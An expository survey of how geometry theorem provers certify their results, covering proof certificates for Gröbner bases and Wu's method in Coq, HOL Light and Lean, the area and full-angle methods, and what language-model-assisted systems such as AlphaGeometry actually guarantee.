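A person could multiply out the parallelogram certificate in a few minutes, but some certificates run to hundreds of thousands of characters. A proof assistant is the natural checker for those, and it can also store the result as a theorem for use in later proofs.

Harrison did this in the proof assistant HOL Light. His program assumes that the theorem is false, turns this assumption into equations using the extra variable, and runs Buchberger's algorithm until it derives 1 = 0. The algorithm keeps a log, from which HOL Light builds an ordinary formal proof. On a 366 MHz laptop, the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point took 13.71 seconds. Most of that time went into rebuilding the proof rather than the search. Harrison attributed this partly to his program not simplifying the cofactors. He also tried his polynomial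 checker on some published identities from number theory and found a misprint in one.

Grégoire and colleagues wanted to make checking in Coq fast enough for harder theorems. They wrote the search program in OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and a short checker in Coq's own language. They then proved in Coq that if the checker accepts a certificate, the conclusion is zero whenever the hypotheses are. To prove a new theorem, Coq only has to run the checker. Recording each algebraic step would have made the proofs far too large.

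They also changed the form of the certificate. A single identity has to express everything in terms of the original hypotheses, which can repeat the same long expression many times. They instead let the certificate define intermediate polynomials and use them afterwards. For the parallelogram, a certificate in this style would be

f₃ = u₃h₃ − x₁h₄ − x₃h₂ − u₁(x₃ − u₃)h₁

u₁u₃²g = 2u₁u₂u₃h₄ + Sf₃.

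The first line shows that f₃, from the triangular set in the previous section, is a combination of the hypotheses. The second line uses f₃ to reach the conclusion. Substituting the first line into the second gives the original certificate.

Their test theorems came mostly from Chou's book. These are some of the results:

| Theorem | Finding (seconds) | Checking (seconds) | Size as one identity (characters) | Size in steps (characters) |
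|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simson | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,541 | 1,238 |
| Pappus | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2,721 | 1,934 |
| Feuerbach (two circles of a triangle touch) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52,569 | 16,999 |
| Ceva (three lines through a triangle's corners) | 181 | 2.5 | 538,644 | 477,414 |
| Pascal (a hexagon in a circle) | 397 | 12 | 732,982 | 864,509 |

Checking a certificate was at least 30 times faster than finding it for the two hardest theorems, but the difference hardly mattered for the easy ones. The stepwise form was usually shorter, except for Pascal's theorem, where it was longer.

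Checking a certificate can take longer than finding it, though. In an artificial test built from Fibonacci numbers, the program found a 630-character certificate in 0.008 seconds, and Coq took 68 seconds to check it. Written as a single identity, the certificate would have had 307,720 characters.

Morley's theorem was the only one they could not turn into a Coq theorem, apart from a few for which their program lacked the computing power, such as the version of Pascal's theorem for general conics. Anyone who wants the theorems that did work in another proof assistant can reuse the certificates and write only a new checker.

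The same arrangement exists for Wu's method. Marić and colleagues mention a Coq development in which an external program generates the certificates and Coq validates them.

*Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sends the polynomials to SageMath or SymPy, two free computer algebra systems. The system returns the cofactors, and Lean checks the identity. Mathlib's usual polynomials are too abstract for fast calculation, so Lean runs the check on a second representation designed for computing. The tool handles polynomials with rational coefficients. The paper's examples use only two variables, whereas Grégoire and colleagues' geometry problems had about 20, so the examples give little indication of how the tool would perform on Ceva's or Pascal's theorem. *MechGeo* (2026) applies this combination of Lean and symbolic computation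 to geometry problems.

Shen and colleagues can also certify that no cofactors exist. The external system sends back a Gröbner basis and a non-zero remainder. Lean checks that the claimed basis is a Gröbner basis, that it generates the same ideal as the hypotheses, and that the remainder is correct. This takes much more checking than confirming that cofactors exist, which requires only one identity. It also doesn't rule out that a power of g is a combination of the hypotheses, as g² is in Pottier's example. The tool therefore has a separate test, again using an extra variable, that rules out all powers of g at once.

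### Proving the algorithm itself correct

One can prove the algorithm correct once instead of checking each answer. Grégoire and colleagues tried this before they turned to certificates. Théry had written a version of Buchberger's algorithm that was proved correct in Coq and could run inside it. But it was an order of magnitude slower than ordinary implementations and could not complete the computation for Ceva's theorem. Almost every improvement to the program also required repairing the proof.

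With certificates, programmers can change the search program freely, since the checker will reject any bad certificate. Harrison gives this as his main reason for preferring them.

Recent Lean work proves the theory behind both algebraic methods. In April 2026, Xiao and colleagues formalised the full Wu–Ritt method. Lean has checked their proofs that pseudo-division satisfies its formula, that the algorithms for characteristic sets and zero decomposition terminate, and that the resulting triangular sets describe exactly the solutions of the original system. The termination proof assumes finitely many variables, which every geometry problem has.

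Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) did the same for Gröbner bases in *Formalizing Gröbner Basis Theory in Lean*. They proved that every finite set of hypotheses has a Gröbner basis, that dividing a polynomial by this basis leaves a unique remainder, and that the remainder is zero exactly when the polynomial is a combination of the hypotheses. They also proved Buchberger's criterion, that a list of polynomials is a Gröbner basis if the test in step 2 above produces nothing new for any pair of them. Parts of this work are already in Mathlib.

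Neither project yet gives Lean users a verified prover they can run. Xiao and colleagues leave the extraction of executable code to future work. Guo and colleagues do not formalise an executable version of Buchberger's algorithm. They plan to compute Gröbner bases outside Lean and verify them inside, so in practice the theorems about the algorithm will support the certificate approach. They credit Isabelle with the most extensive formalisation of Gröbner bases, including certified implementations of some of the faster modern algorithms.

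### What remains to be trusted

Both approaches rely on the proof assistant's kernel. With a certificate, a bug in SageMath or in an OCaml program can make the search fail but cannot make a false theorem pass. A verified algorithm also requires trust in the way it runs, which includes the code extraction tool and the compiler if it runs outside the proof assistant.

The translation into coordinates has to be checked separately. In Grégoire and colleagues' Coq files, "parallel" is the name of an equation between coordinates. That equation also holds when certain points coincide, so a theorem that concludes "parallel" proves only that the lines are parallel or that two of the points are the same. Marić and colleagues observe that the Coq developments therefore prove statements about algebra, with no formal link to geometry as Euclid or Hilbert set it out.

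Their work in Isabelle covers part of the gap. They wrote the translation as a program and proved that if the resulting polynomial statement is true, then so is the geometric statement in the Cartesian plane. In 2012 the link between the Cartesian plane and axioms for geometry was still missing, but researchers working in Coq have since built coordinates from such axioms.

The non-degeneracy conditions need the most human attention. Desargues' theorem says that if the three lines joining corresponding corners of two triangles meet at a point, then the corresponding sides, extended if necessary, meet in three points on one line. When Grégoire and colleagues first ran their program on this theorem, the factor in the certificate split into seven parts. They translated each part back into a geometric condition by hand and added all seven conditions to the theorem.

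Some of these conditions exclude valid figures. The coordinate system has S at the origin and a corner A of the first triangle on the x-axis. One condition requires A and another corner, B, to have different x-coordinates, which rules out every figure in which AB is perpendicular to SA. Desargues' theorem is true for those figures too, but the Coq theorem doesn't cover them.

A condition can also contradict the other hypotheses. No figure then satisfies all of them, so the theorem is true but useless, and the checker still accepts a valid certificate for it. The earlier example with x² + 1 = 0 has this problem if x must be a real number, even though its certificate is valid. Grégoire and colleagues found that detecting such contradictions could require an extremely large amount of computation.

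One example figure is enough to rule out a contradiction. For the parallelogram, we can take A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (2, 1), D = (1, 1) and N = (1, ½). All four hypothesis polynomials are then zero, and u₁u₃ = 1.

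## Which geometry provers give proofs that people can read?

The provers that give readable proofs work with areas and angles instead of coordinates. Shang-Ching Chou, who had proved 512 theorems with Wu's method, developed the best-known ones with Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang from the early 1990s on. The output of Wu's method is a polynomial calculation, which is hard to read as a proof. Even the short certificate for the parallelogram theorem gives little idea of why the diagonals bisect each other. *The Area Method* (Janičić, Narboux and Quaresma, 2009) makes the same criticism of Gröbner bases and other algebraic techniques.

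### Areas instead of coordinates

Their area method describes a figure with three quantities:

- The signed area S(ABC) is the area of triangle ABC, with a plus sign if the path from A to B to C runs anticlockwise and a minus sign if it runs clockwise. Swapping two letters changes the sign, so S(ACB) = −S(ABC), but S(BCA) = S(ABC).
- The ratio AB/CD of two parallel segments is positive if they point the same way and negative if they point in opposite ways.
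- The Pythagoras difference P(ABC) is AB² + CB² − AC². For a proper triangle, it is zero exactly when the angle at B is a right angle.

Many geometric relations become equations in these quantities:

| Relation | Equation |
|---|---|
| A, B and C lie on one line | S(ABC) = 0 |
| AB is parallel to CD | S(ACD) = S(BCD) |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | P(ACD) = P(BCD) |
| AB and CD are equally long | P(ABA) = P(CDC) |
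| A, B, C and D lie on one circle | S(CAD) · P(CBD) = S(CBD) · P(CAD) |

The second equation holds because triangles ACD and BCD share the side CD. Their signed areas are equal when A and B are equally far from the line CD and on the same side of it.

The user has to state the problem as a construction that starts with free points and adds one new point at each step, such as the intersection of two lines or the foot of a perpendicular. The prover then removes the constructed points from the conclusion, starting with the last one. For each kind of construction and each quantity, one of thirteen elimination lemmas gives an equal expression that doesn't contain that point. If M is the midpoint of UV, for example, S(ABM) is the average of S(ABU) and S(ABV).

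In the end only free points remain. The areas of the triangles they form may still depend on each other, since S(ABC) = S(ABD) + S(ADC) + S(DBC) for any four points. The prover rewrites everything in terms of three reference points, which leaves an equation between independent variables. If the two sides are identical, the theorem is true. Otherwise, some choice of values makes them differ, and those values describe a counterexample.

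### Ceva's theorem, line by line

Let P be a point in the plane of triangle ABC. The line AP meets BC at D, BP meets AC at E, and CP meets AB at F. Ceva's theorem says that

AF/FB · BD/DC · CE/EA = 1.

The only elimination lemma it needs is the co-side theorem. If line XY meets line UV at M, then XM/YM = S(XUV)/S(YUV). Triangles XUV and YUV share the base UV, so their areas are in the same ratio as their heights, which are in the same ratio as the distances XM and YM.

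The point F lies on AB and CP, so AF/BF = S(ACP)/S(BCP). The theorem has FB where this has BF, which changes the sign, and swapping two letters in S(ACP) changes it back. This gives AF/FB = S(APC)/S(BCP). The same lemma removes E and then D, as in the proof that Quaresma and Janičić (2006) give in *Framework for Constructive Geometry*:

| Left side of the equation | What happened |
|---|---|
| AF/FB · BD/DC · CE/EA | the statement |
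| S(APC)/S(BCP) · BD/DC · CE/EA | F removed |
| S(APC)/S(BCP) · BD/DC · S(CPB)/S(ABP) | E removed |
| S(APC)/S(BCP) · S(BPA)/S(CAP) · S(CPB)/S(ABP) | D removed |
| 1 | equal areas cancelled |

The last line follows because S(APC) = S(CAP), S(BPA) = S(ABP) and S(CPB) = S(BCP). For instance, if P is inside the triangle and the areas of ABP, BCP and CAP are 1, 2 and 3, the three ratios are 3/2, 1/3 and 2. If P is outside, some of the areas are negative, but the proof is the same.

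By comparison, the certificate that Grégoire and colleagues computed for Ceva's theorem had more than 470,000 characters, even in its shorter form.

### How long the proofs are

Chou, Gao and Zhang's program came with a list of 400 theorems it had proved. According to the developers' figures, quoted in *Measuring the Readability of Geometric Proofs* (Quaresma and Graziani, 2023), 42.6 per cent of the proofs in their collection used at most 10 elimination lemmas, and 73.2 per cent used at most 20. In about two-thirds of the proofs, no polynomial had more than five terms.

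These figures leave out the routine simplification steps between eliminations. GCLC, a geometry drawing program with a built-in area-method prover, prints those steps too. *GeoThms* (Quaresma and Janičić, 2006) reproduces GCLC's 32-step proof of Ceva's theorem, which consists of 3 eliminations, 6 geometric simplifications and 23 algebraic ones.

Some theorems that are easy to state have long proofs. Quaresma and Graziani report 591 steps for the theorem that the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's sides meet at one point. A theorem about the distances from a triangle's corners to a line through its centroid took 4,119 steps.

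### Angles between lines

Proofs in school geometry often have to distinguish cases because of how angles are defined. For example, if A, B, C and D lie on a circle, the angles ABC and ADC are equal when B and D are on the same side of the line AC, and add up to 180° when they are on opposite sides. A proof that uses this fact has to establish which case applies, and the case can change when someone redraws the figure.

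The full angle ∠[u, v] avoids this. It is the angle by which line u must turn anticlockwise to become parallel to line v, taken modulo 180° because a half-turn leaves a line's direction unchanged. Two lines are parallel exactly when their full angle is zero. For any third line l, ∠[u, l] + ∠[l, v] = ∠[u, v], however the lines are arranged.

If angle ABC is 70° and angle ADC is 110°, with B and D on opposite sides of AC, the turns from line AB to line BC and from line AD to line DC go in opposite directions. The full angles are 70° and −110°, up to a common change of sign. They differ by 180°, so they are the same full angle. The same rule therefore applies whether B and D are on the same side of AC or on opposite sides. Four points A, B, C and D, no three of them on a line, lie on a circle exactly when ∠[AB, BC] = ∠[AD, DC].

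In *Visually Dynamic Presentation of Proofs in Plane Geometry*, Ye, Chou and Gao (2009) give an example with two circles that cross at C and D. A line through C meets the first circle again at H and the second at F. A line through D meets the first circle again at G and the second at E. The theorem is that GH is parallel to EF. They draw four versions of the figure, each needing a different textbook proof, but a single proof using full angles covers all four.

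### Deriving every fact the rules allow

A deductive database prover can find that proof. It starts with the facts in the problem, applies each of its rules wherever it fits, and adds the results to its list of facts. It repeats this until no new fact appears. If the program adds no points to the figure, there are only finitely many facts of each kind to find, so it has to stop. For the two circles, the relevant chain is short:

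1. C, D, G and H lie on a circle, so ∠[GH, HC] = ∠[GD, DC].
2. C, D, E and F lie on a circle, so ∠[EF, FC] = ∠[ED, DC].
3. HC and FC are the same line, and so are GD and ED. The right sides of steps 1 and 2 are therefore equal, which means that GH and EF make the same full angle with the line HF.
4. Two lines that make the same full angle with a third line are parallel, so GH is parallel to EF.

The finished list also contains many facts unrelated to the conclusion. Ye and colleagues' program lets the user click any of them to see its proof.

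Their full-angle method starts the same way. If the conclusion isn't on the list, the program works backwards from it, removing points and lines from the full angles. The original version had 14 basic rules and 7 combined ones. The program can use a fact from the list as a lemma and prove it separately, which keeps the main argument short. Its proof of Miquel's theorem for five lines has 46 steps, but only 12 are in the main argument.

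Deduction engines of this type also do the symbolic part of the work in AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems.

### How the families compare

| | Wu's method and Gröbner bases | Area method | Full angles and deductive databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | assumptions and conclusions that are equations | equations about points constructed one at a time | whatever follows from the rules, especially about circles and angles |
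| If the prover finds no proof | the theorem may be false, but this needs further work | the theorem is false | nothing follows |
| Length of proofs | polynomials with up to thousands of terms | often under 20 eliminations, but sometimes thousands of steps in full | often short, with lemmas shown separately |
| What one has to trust | the whole calculation, or a small checker if there is a certificate | the elimination lemmas and the simplification | the rules and the program that applies them |

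The area method covers fewer statements than Wu's method. It can construct an intersection of a line and a circle, or of two circles, only if the other intersection is already in the figure. It then defines the new point as a mirror image of the old one, as Wang did for the secant theorem.

This restriction also makes a failed proof informative. Each step determines exactly one point, so the prover can't mix up two intersections, as Wu's method did in the chord example. However, not every program implements the complete method. GCLC leaves out the final conversion to independent variables, so it sometimes neither proves nor disproves a statement. The method is also slower than the algebraic provers.

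When a deductive database stops without reaching the conclusion, the theorem may still be true. The proof may need a rule that the database lacks or an extra point that isn't in the figure.

### Narboux's formalisation in Coq

An error in an elimination lemma could affect every proof that uses it. To reduce this risk, Julien Narboux built the area method into Coq, so that Coq checks every step and its kernel checks the finished proof again. *A Decision Procedure for Geometry in Coq* describes the first version, from 2004, which handled signed areas and ratios but not Pythagoras differences. It had 6,500 lines and proved 20 examples, including the theorems of Ceva, Pascal and Desargues, in a couple of minutes. Narboux later added Pythagoras differences, and the *coq-area-method* package for Rocq (Coq's new name) now includes more than 100 theorems that it proves automatically.

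The full development contains more than 700 formally proved lemmas. They guarantee that any proof the program produces is correct, but not that the program finds a proof of every true theorem within the method's range.

The work exposed an error in one of the original elimination lemmas. Suppose we construct Y by starting at W and moving r times the step from U to V. The correct lemma is

P(AYB) = P(AWB) + r(P(AVB) − P(AUB) + 2P(WUV)) − r(1 − r)P(UVU).

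The published version lacked the 2 in front of P(WUV). For example, if A, B and U are all at (0, 0), V and W are at (1, 0), and r = 1, then Y is at (2, 0) and P(AYB) is 8. The correct formula gives 2 + (2 − 0 + 4) − 0 = 8, while the published one gives 6. Narboux also found that another lemma needed an extra condition, because without it the formula could contain a ratio of segments that aren't parallel.

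Programs that use the same lemmas can prove slightly different theorems. *The Area Method in the Wolfram Language* (2022) lists five earlier implementations and notes that they differ especially in how they treat non-degeneracy conditions. Some elimination lemmas have one formula for a point on a certain line and another for a point off it. If GCLC can't determine which applies, it assumes that the point is off the line and adds that assumption to the theorem's conditions. The Coq version proves both cases and leaves the theorem unchanged.

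The Coq version assumes that the construction is possible. If a user draws CD parallel to AB and then asks for the point where the two lines meet, any conclusion about that point is trivially true. GCLC avoids this by drawing an example figure first. If a construction step fails in the drawing, GCLC doesn't send the conjecture to the prover.

### Does readability add assurance?

A readable proof may only help people understand a result, not assure them that it is correct. Narboux's program prints a separate explanation for people because the formal proofs that Coq checks are unreadable, but the assurance comes from the formal proofs. The missing factor of 2 also supports this view, since the lemma had been in print for at least ten years before the formalisation exposed the error.

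Readers also overlook gaps that a diagram seems to fill. The usual textbook proof that the diagonals of a parallelogram ABCD bisect each other uses congruent triangles and relies on the angles BAC and DCA being equal. This requires B and D to be on opposite sides of the line AC. Ye and colleagues point out that textbooks assume this, although it is harder to prove than the theorem itself.

Readable output can add assurance because a person has to judge whether the prover's theorem is the intended one, and readable output makes this much easier. At the end of its proof of Ceva's theorem, GCLC lists six conditions in ordinary terms, such as "lines AB and PC are not parallel". A reader can see at once that F, the point where these lines meet, wouldn't exist if they were parallel. For Desargues' theorem, Grégoire and colleagues had to translate seven algebraic factors back into geometry by hand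 before anyone could judge them this way.

People can also check a short proof without software. Anyone who knows the co-side theorem can confirm the proof of Ceva's theorem by hand in a few minutes, even if GCLC has bugs.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different things. Readability helps people confirm the statement and its conditions however long the proof is, but it helps them confirm the proof itself only if it is short. Few people would reliably check 4,119 steps, but a kernel can. It is less clear how short a proof must be. Quaresma and Graziani propose a numerical measure of readability, with cut-offs based on 71 machine proofs, but they haven't yet tested it on readers.

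They also suggest a way to produce a single proof that people can read and a machine can check. At its most detailed setting, GCLC prints enough for a proof assistant such as Coq to check the argument, although someone would first have to write a program to convert the output.

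## What is certified when a language model works with a geometry prover?

A deductive database can't supply the extra points that many olympiad proofs need. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, uses a language model to propose them (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

The model contributes only these points to the proof. A deduction engine derives every step, so any guarantee has to come from the engine, the diagram it uses and the formal statement it starts with.

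### How the work is divided

Trinh and colleagues give the example of a triangle ABC with AB = AC, where the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine derives what it can from AB = AC but does not reach the goal. The model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal.

This loop repeats for harder problems. Each time the engine gets stuck, the model takes the problem and the constructions so far as input and writes one more construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The engine then runs again with the extra point. AlphaGeometry explores up to 512 alternative sets of constructions in parallel, for at most 16 rounds.

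The engine combines a deductive database with a linear algebra component, which writes equal angles as equations between the directions of lines and equal ratios as equations between the logarithms of lengths. For example, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d. Elimination finds all such consequences, including those that would otherwise need a long chain of geometric rules. Adding this component raised the number of test problems the engine could solve without a language model from 7 to 14 out of 30.

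The model learned from the engine's output, not from human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated random figures, let the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the assumptions it needed. When the proof of a fact used a point that the statement of the fact didn't need, they moved that point from the statement into the proof, which gave the model an example of a useful construction. About 9 million of their 100 million synthetic theorems included such a construction.

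### Why a bad suggestion only wastes time

If the model proposes a useless point, the engine derives irrelevant facts and doesn't reach the conclusion. The program loses a few seconds and tries another point. If the engine is correct, the suggestion can't make a false theorem pass, because each fact still has to follow from earlier ones by a rule. A conclusion that doesn't mention the new point is true of the original figure, since drawing the midpoint of BC, for example, doesn't change the triangle.

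However, if the language model suggests a new point that is the intersection of two lines, the proof covers only figures in which those lines meet. So although the suggestion can't add a false step, it can add a non-degeneracy condition to the theorem.

Most suggestions are useless. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the successor system's models on 26 problems that need extra points. A model's most probable answer alone led to a proof for two problems, and 32 varied answers per problem led to proofs for nine. The full system solves all 26 by trying far more answers.

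AlphaGeometry2 also gives its models information that a proof could not use as premises. Before proposing a point, the model receives the facts the engine has derived, the further facts that would follow if the conclusion were true, and the facts that only look true in the diagram. A proof would be circular if it assumed the second group and unfounded if it assumed the third. Here, those two groups can only influence which point the model proposes.

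The suggestions don't have to come from a model. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, added points at random and solved 25 of the 30 test problems, matching AlphaGeometry's reported result. Their engine was about 20 times faster, so they had time for more bad guesses.

### An error in the engine

The same paper shows that an engine can produce an invalid proof. In AlphaGeometry's published solution to problem 1 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the ninth step uses ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE to conclude that the lines PO and PM make the same angle as the lines DO and DE. This would follow if ∠ONM and ∠ONE were equal, as they are when M, N and E lie on one line, but the proof hasn't established that they do. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake and therefore credit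 AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25.

Trinh and colleagues had written that the system verifies each step "logically and numerically". The numerical check compares a step's conclusion with the coordinates of a sample figure, so it can expose a false conclusion but not a bad derivation of a true one. The olympiad theorem is true, but the system's argument for it is wrong, and the wrong step came from the symbolic program, not the language model.

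It is also hard to tell which rules a proof depends on. *Newclid* (2024), which presents a rewritten version of AlphaGeometry, distinguishes three sources of new facts in the original engine: a file of listed rules, the algebraic component, and undocumented functions in the code. Rules that exist only inside these functions are harder to review than published lemmas, and Narboux's work on the area method showed that even a published lemma can be wrong for a decade.

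In principle, the printed proof could serve as a certificate, since each line gives the facts it uses and a small program with a vetted list of rules could check it. For these systems, though, people have done most of the additional checking. A coach of the United States team recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems, and an IMO gold medallist went through Duan and colleagues' proofs for the 30-problem test. *MechGeo* uses Lean to check proofs instead.

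### What the engine takes from the diagram

Many geometric rules have side conditions, for example that three points don't lie on one line. Proving each of these would be tedious, so the engine checks them in a diagram with numerical coordinates.

One rule in AlphaGeometry2 concerns two triangles that match in two sides and an angle not between them. Such triangles can have different shapes, but they must be congruent if the side opposite the angle is the longer of the two. The engine checks the lengths in its diagram before applying the rule, so the proof doesn't cover figures that satisfy the same assumptions but in which that side is the shorter one. AlphaGeometry2 prints these checks as separate lines in the proof, so a reader can at least see which facts came from the diagram.

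*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into its formal language. Its engine, Euclidea, must be given facts about lengths and angles or derive them, but it reads from the diagram whether two points are on the same side of a line. This follows the practice of Euclid's *Elements* and gives proofs that resemble those in school textbooks, but part of each proof then depends on the drawing. *Euclid-Omni* suggests connecting Euclidea to Lean as future work.

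A diagram is a single example, so it can't show that a condition holds in every figure the problem allows. A condition such as "these three points are not on one line" usually fails only in degenerate figures, but a condition about sides or order may fail in a whole range of ordinary ones. A careful reader therefore has to ask whether the original problem guarantees each condition that was checked in the diagram.

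### What the engine is asked to prove

AlphaGeometry starts from a formal statement that a person has written. Problem 1 of the 2004 contest asks for a proof that a point P lies on the side BC of a triangle, but the translated problem asks only for a proof that P, B and C lie on one line. AlphaGeometry's proof of this doesn't need the original problem's assumption that a point O is the midpoint of BC, so its theorem is more general in that respect. The theorem is also weaker than the original, because it doesn't guarantee that P is between B and C.

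Language models now also do some of this translation. For AlphaGeometry2, Google's Gemini translates a problem five times and combines the attempts into one answer. This worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the formal language can express. Duan and colleagues had less success with GPT-4o on a larger and more varied collection. Fewer than a fifth of its translations worked without manual correction and passed a numerical test, so the researchers revised the others by hand where their language allowed it.

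A bad translation, unlike a bad suggestion for a point, can undermine the result, because the engine may then prove an easier theorem than the original. The numerical test confirms that the translated conclusion holds in a diagram of the translated problem, but it doesn't check the translation against the original wording.

### The test on 30 problems

Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with older provers on 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022, which they translated for the test. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. They reported that Wu's method solved 10 and Gröbner bases solved 4. Their engine solved 14 on its own and 18 with a list of hand-written rules for adding points.

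A few months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, repeated the test for Wu's method and got 15. They also combined it with other provers by running both and accepting whichever finished:

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, as Trinh and colleagues reported it | 10 |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | 15 |
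| AlphaGeometry's engine without the model | 14 |
| Wu's method and the engine | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 |

Computing time doesn't explain the difference between 10 and 15 solved problems. Trinh and colleagues allowed 48 hours per problem, while Sinha and colleagues allowed five minutes on a laptop. Of the 15 problems solved on the laptop, 14 took less than five seconds and one took three minutes. The laptop ran out of memory on the others.

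Both groups used existing software. Sinha and colleagues ran Java Geometry Expert, and Trinh and colleagues cite the same program, so the most likely cause is the way the problems were entered. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems again by hand for this program and checked the resulting equations for several of them. As the parallelogram showed, the order in which the points are constructed affects how many eliminations Wu's method needs. A poorly chosen description can make the polynomials too large to store.

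Even the figure of 15 reflects the software as much as the method. The program lacked the constructions needed to enter four of the 30 problems. Trinh and colleagues note that Wu's method can in theory decide all 30.

Wu's method solved 15 problems and the engine solved 14. Together they solved 21, so only eight were solved by both. Wu's method fails when its polynomials outgrow the memory, while the engine fails when it lacks a rule or a point. Wu's method doesn't need anyone to think of an extra point, which may be why it solved two problems that AlphaGeometry did not, one from 2008 and one from 2021.

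Certification is also stronger when two provers succeed on the same problem. AlphaGeometry and Wu's method solved 13 problems in common. Two unrelated programs proved each of these theorems from separately prepared translations, so a bug or translation error would have to affect both to go unnoticed. This doesn't validate the steps of AlphaGeometry's proofs, though. If Wu's method wasn't among the provers that solved the 2020 problem, the corrected total for the combination is 26.

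### Later systems

Newer systems have made the 30-problem test too easy. The table gives each system's score on it, with and without extra points.

| System | What proposes the points | Engine alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | a small language model | 14 | 25 (24 after the correction) |
| TongGeometry (2024) | a pair of language models | 18 | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry2 (2025) | several language models | 15 | 30 |
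| HAGeo (2025) | fixed heuristics and chance | 15 | 28 |
| Euclid-Omni (2026) | a language model | 16 | 22 |

A fairer measure for AlphaGeometry2 is the set of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which its developers count as 50 after splitting some into parts. It solves 42 of them, or 84 per cent, whereas AlphaGeometry solved 54 per cent. Much of the gain comes from a richer formal language, which can express sums of lengths or angles, points that move along a line or circle, and points that must satisfy three or more conditions at once. This language covers 88 per cent of the problems, up from 66. The other 12 per cent involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. AlphaGeometry2 therefore failed on two of the 44 problems it could attempt.

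TongGeometry, a system from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, uses one model to propose points and another to estimate how many steps remain (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*). It needed at most 38 minutes per problem on a machine with a single graphics card. On a set of 225 problems compiled by its developers, it solved 183, while AlphaGeometry solved 102.

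A gold medallist judged TongGeometry's solution to problem 4 of the 2024 contest correct, but a reader may still have to supply part of the argument. The problem is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°. TongGeometry works with full angles, which ignore half-turns, and proves ∠KIL = ∠XPY. The two statements agree because the turn from IK to IL and the turn from PX to PY go in opposite directions. If they went the same way, the equation would mean that the ordinary angles are equal. The directions follow from the arrangement of the points, which is not part of the equation.

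HAGeo, Duan and colleagues' full system, uses no neural network. It calculates coordinates for the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that seem to pass through one point or a midpoint that seems to lie on a circle. It then adds such a point and reruns the engine, up to several thousand times. The coincidence is only a hint, so the engine must still prove any fact it uses about the point. On a new set of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 287 and AlphaGeometry solved 177. On the 22 hardest, HAGeo solved two and AlphaGeometry solved none.

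The opposite approach gives the language model more to do. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents InternGeometry, which adapts a general-purpose model. The model reasons in ordinary language and proposes intermediate claims as well as points. It can use a claim in later steps only if an engine based on Newclid proves it. An attempt can include 200 such exchanges. InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry2, and did much worse when it could propose only points. A false claim still only wastes time, so the model can do more of the planning without weakening the guarantee.

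### When the model writes the whole solution

When a general language model writes a proof in prose, no symbolic engine checks its steps, so any false step remains in the proof.

In early tests this made prose solutions nearly worthless. GPT-4 wrote no acceptable solution to any of the 30 problems, and Zhang and colleagues got the same result from GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024. When asked to prove a well-known theorem, these models often cited it as established and applied it. General models have since become far better. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO with solutions written entirely in natural language. They received full credit for five problems.

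Unlike an engine's proof, that credit rests on graders who read the solutions and found no serious mistake. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem from the same contest in 20 seconds, starting from the natural-language text. Someone who trusts the engine, the diagram and the translation doesn't need to trust the language model to accept that proof. With a prose solution, a reader has to check every sentence, and a very capable model's rare errors may be harder to spot.

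In an intermediate arrangement, Chervonyi and colleagues asked their models to write complete proofs in AlphaGeometry2's formal language, without help from the engine. A separate program then took each step, gave a fresh copy of the engine only the premises and rule that the step cited, and tested whether the conclusion followed. The models made very few grammatical errors, and most of their steps were correct, but they couldn't produce complete proofs. The experiment shows that an engine can check a model's reasoning one step at a time if the model writes in a language the engine can read.

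One advantage of prose is that nobody has to translate the problem. A model that answers the 2004 problem in its original wording has to show that P lies between B and C, which the version given to AlphaGeometry's engine did not require. A grader can deduct marks if the model doesn't show this.

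## Which statements can algebraic geometry provers not settle?

Wu's method could not have settled the 2004 problem as originally worded, because it can't express that P lies between B and C. In *Basic principles of mechanical theorem proving in elementary geometries*, Wu (1986) limited the method to theorems that don't involve order, and gave betweenness as his example of what it excludes.

### The exact class

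Buchholtz gives the logical form of the statements that the method covers. In the notation used so far, it is:

for all values of the coordinates, if h₁ = 0, …, hₖ = 0 and d₁ ≠ 0, …, dₘ ≠ 0, then g = 0.

All of these are polynomials with rational coefficients. The list of coordinates is fixed, so the theorem concerns a fixed number of points.

Some other statements can be rewritten in a form these provers can handle. The conclusion "g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 0" becomes two theorems, and "g₁ = 0 or g₂ = 0" becomes g₁g₂ = 0.

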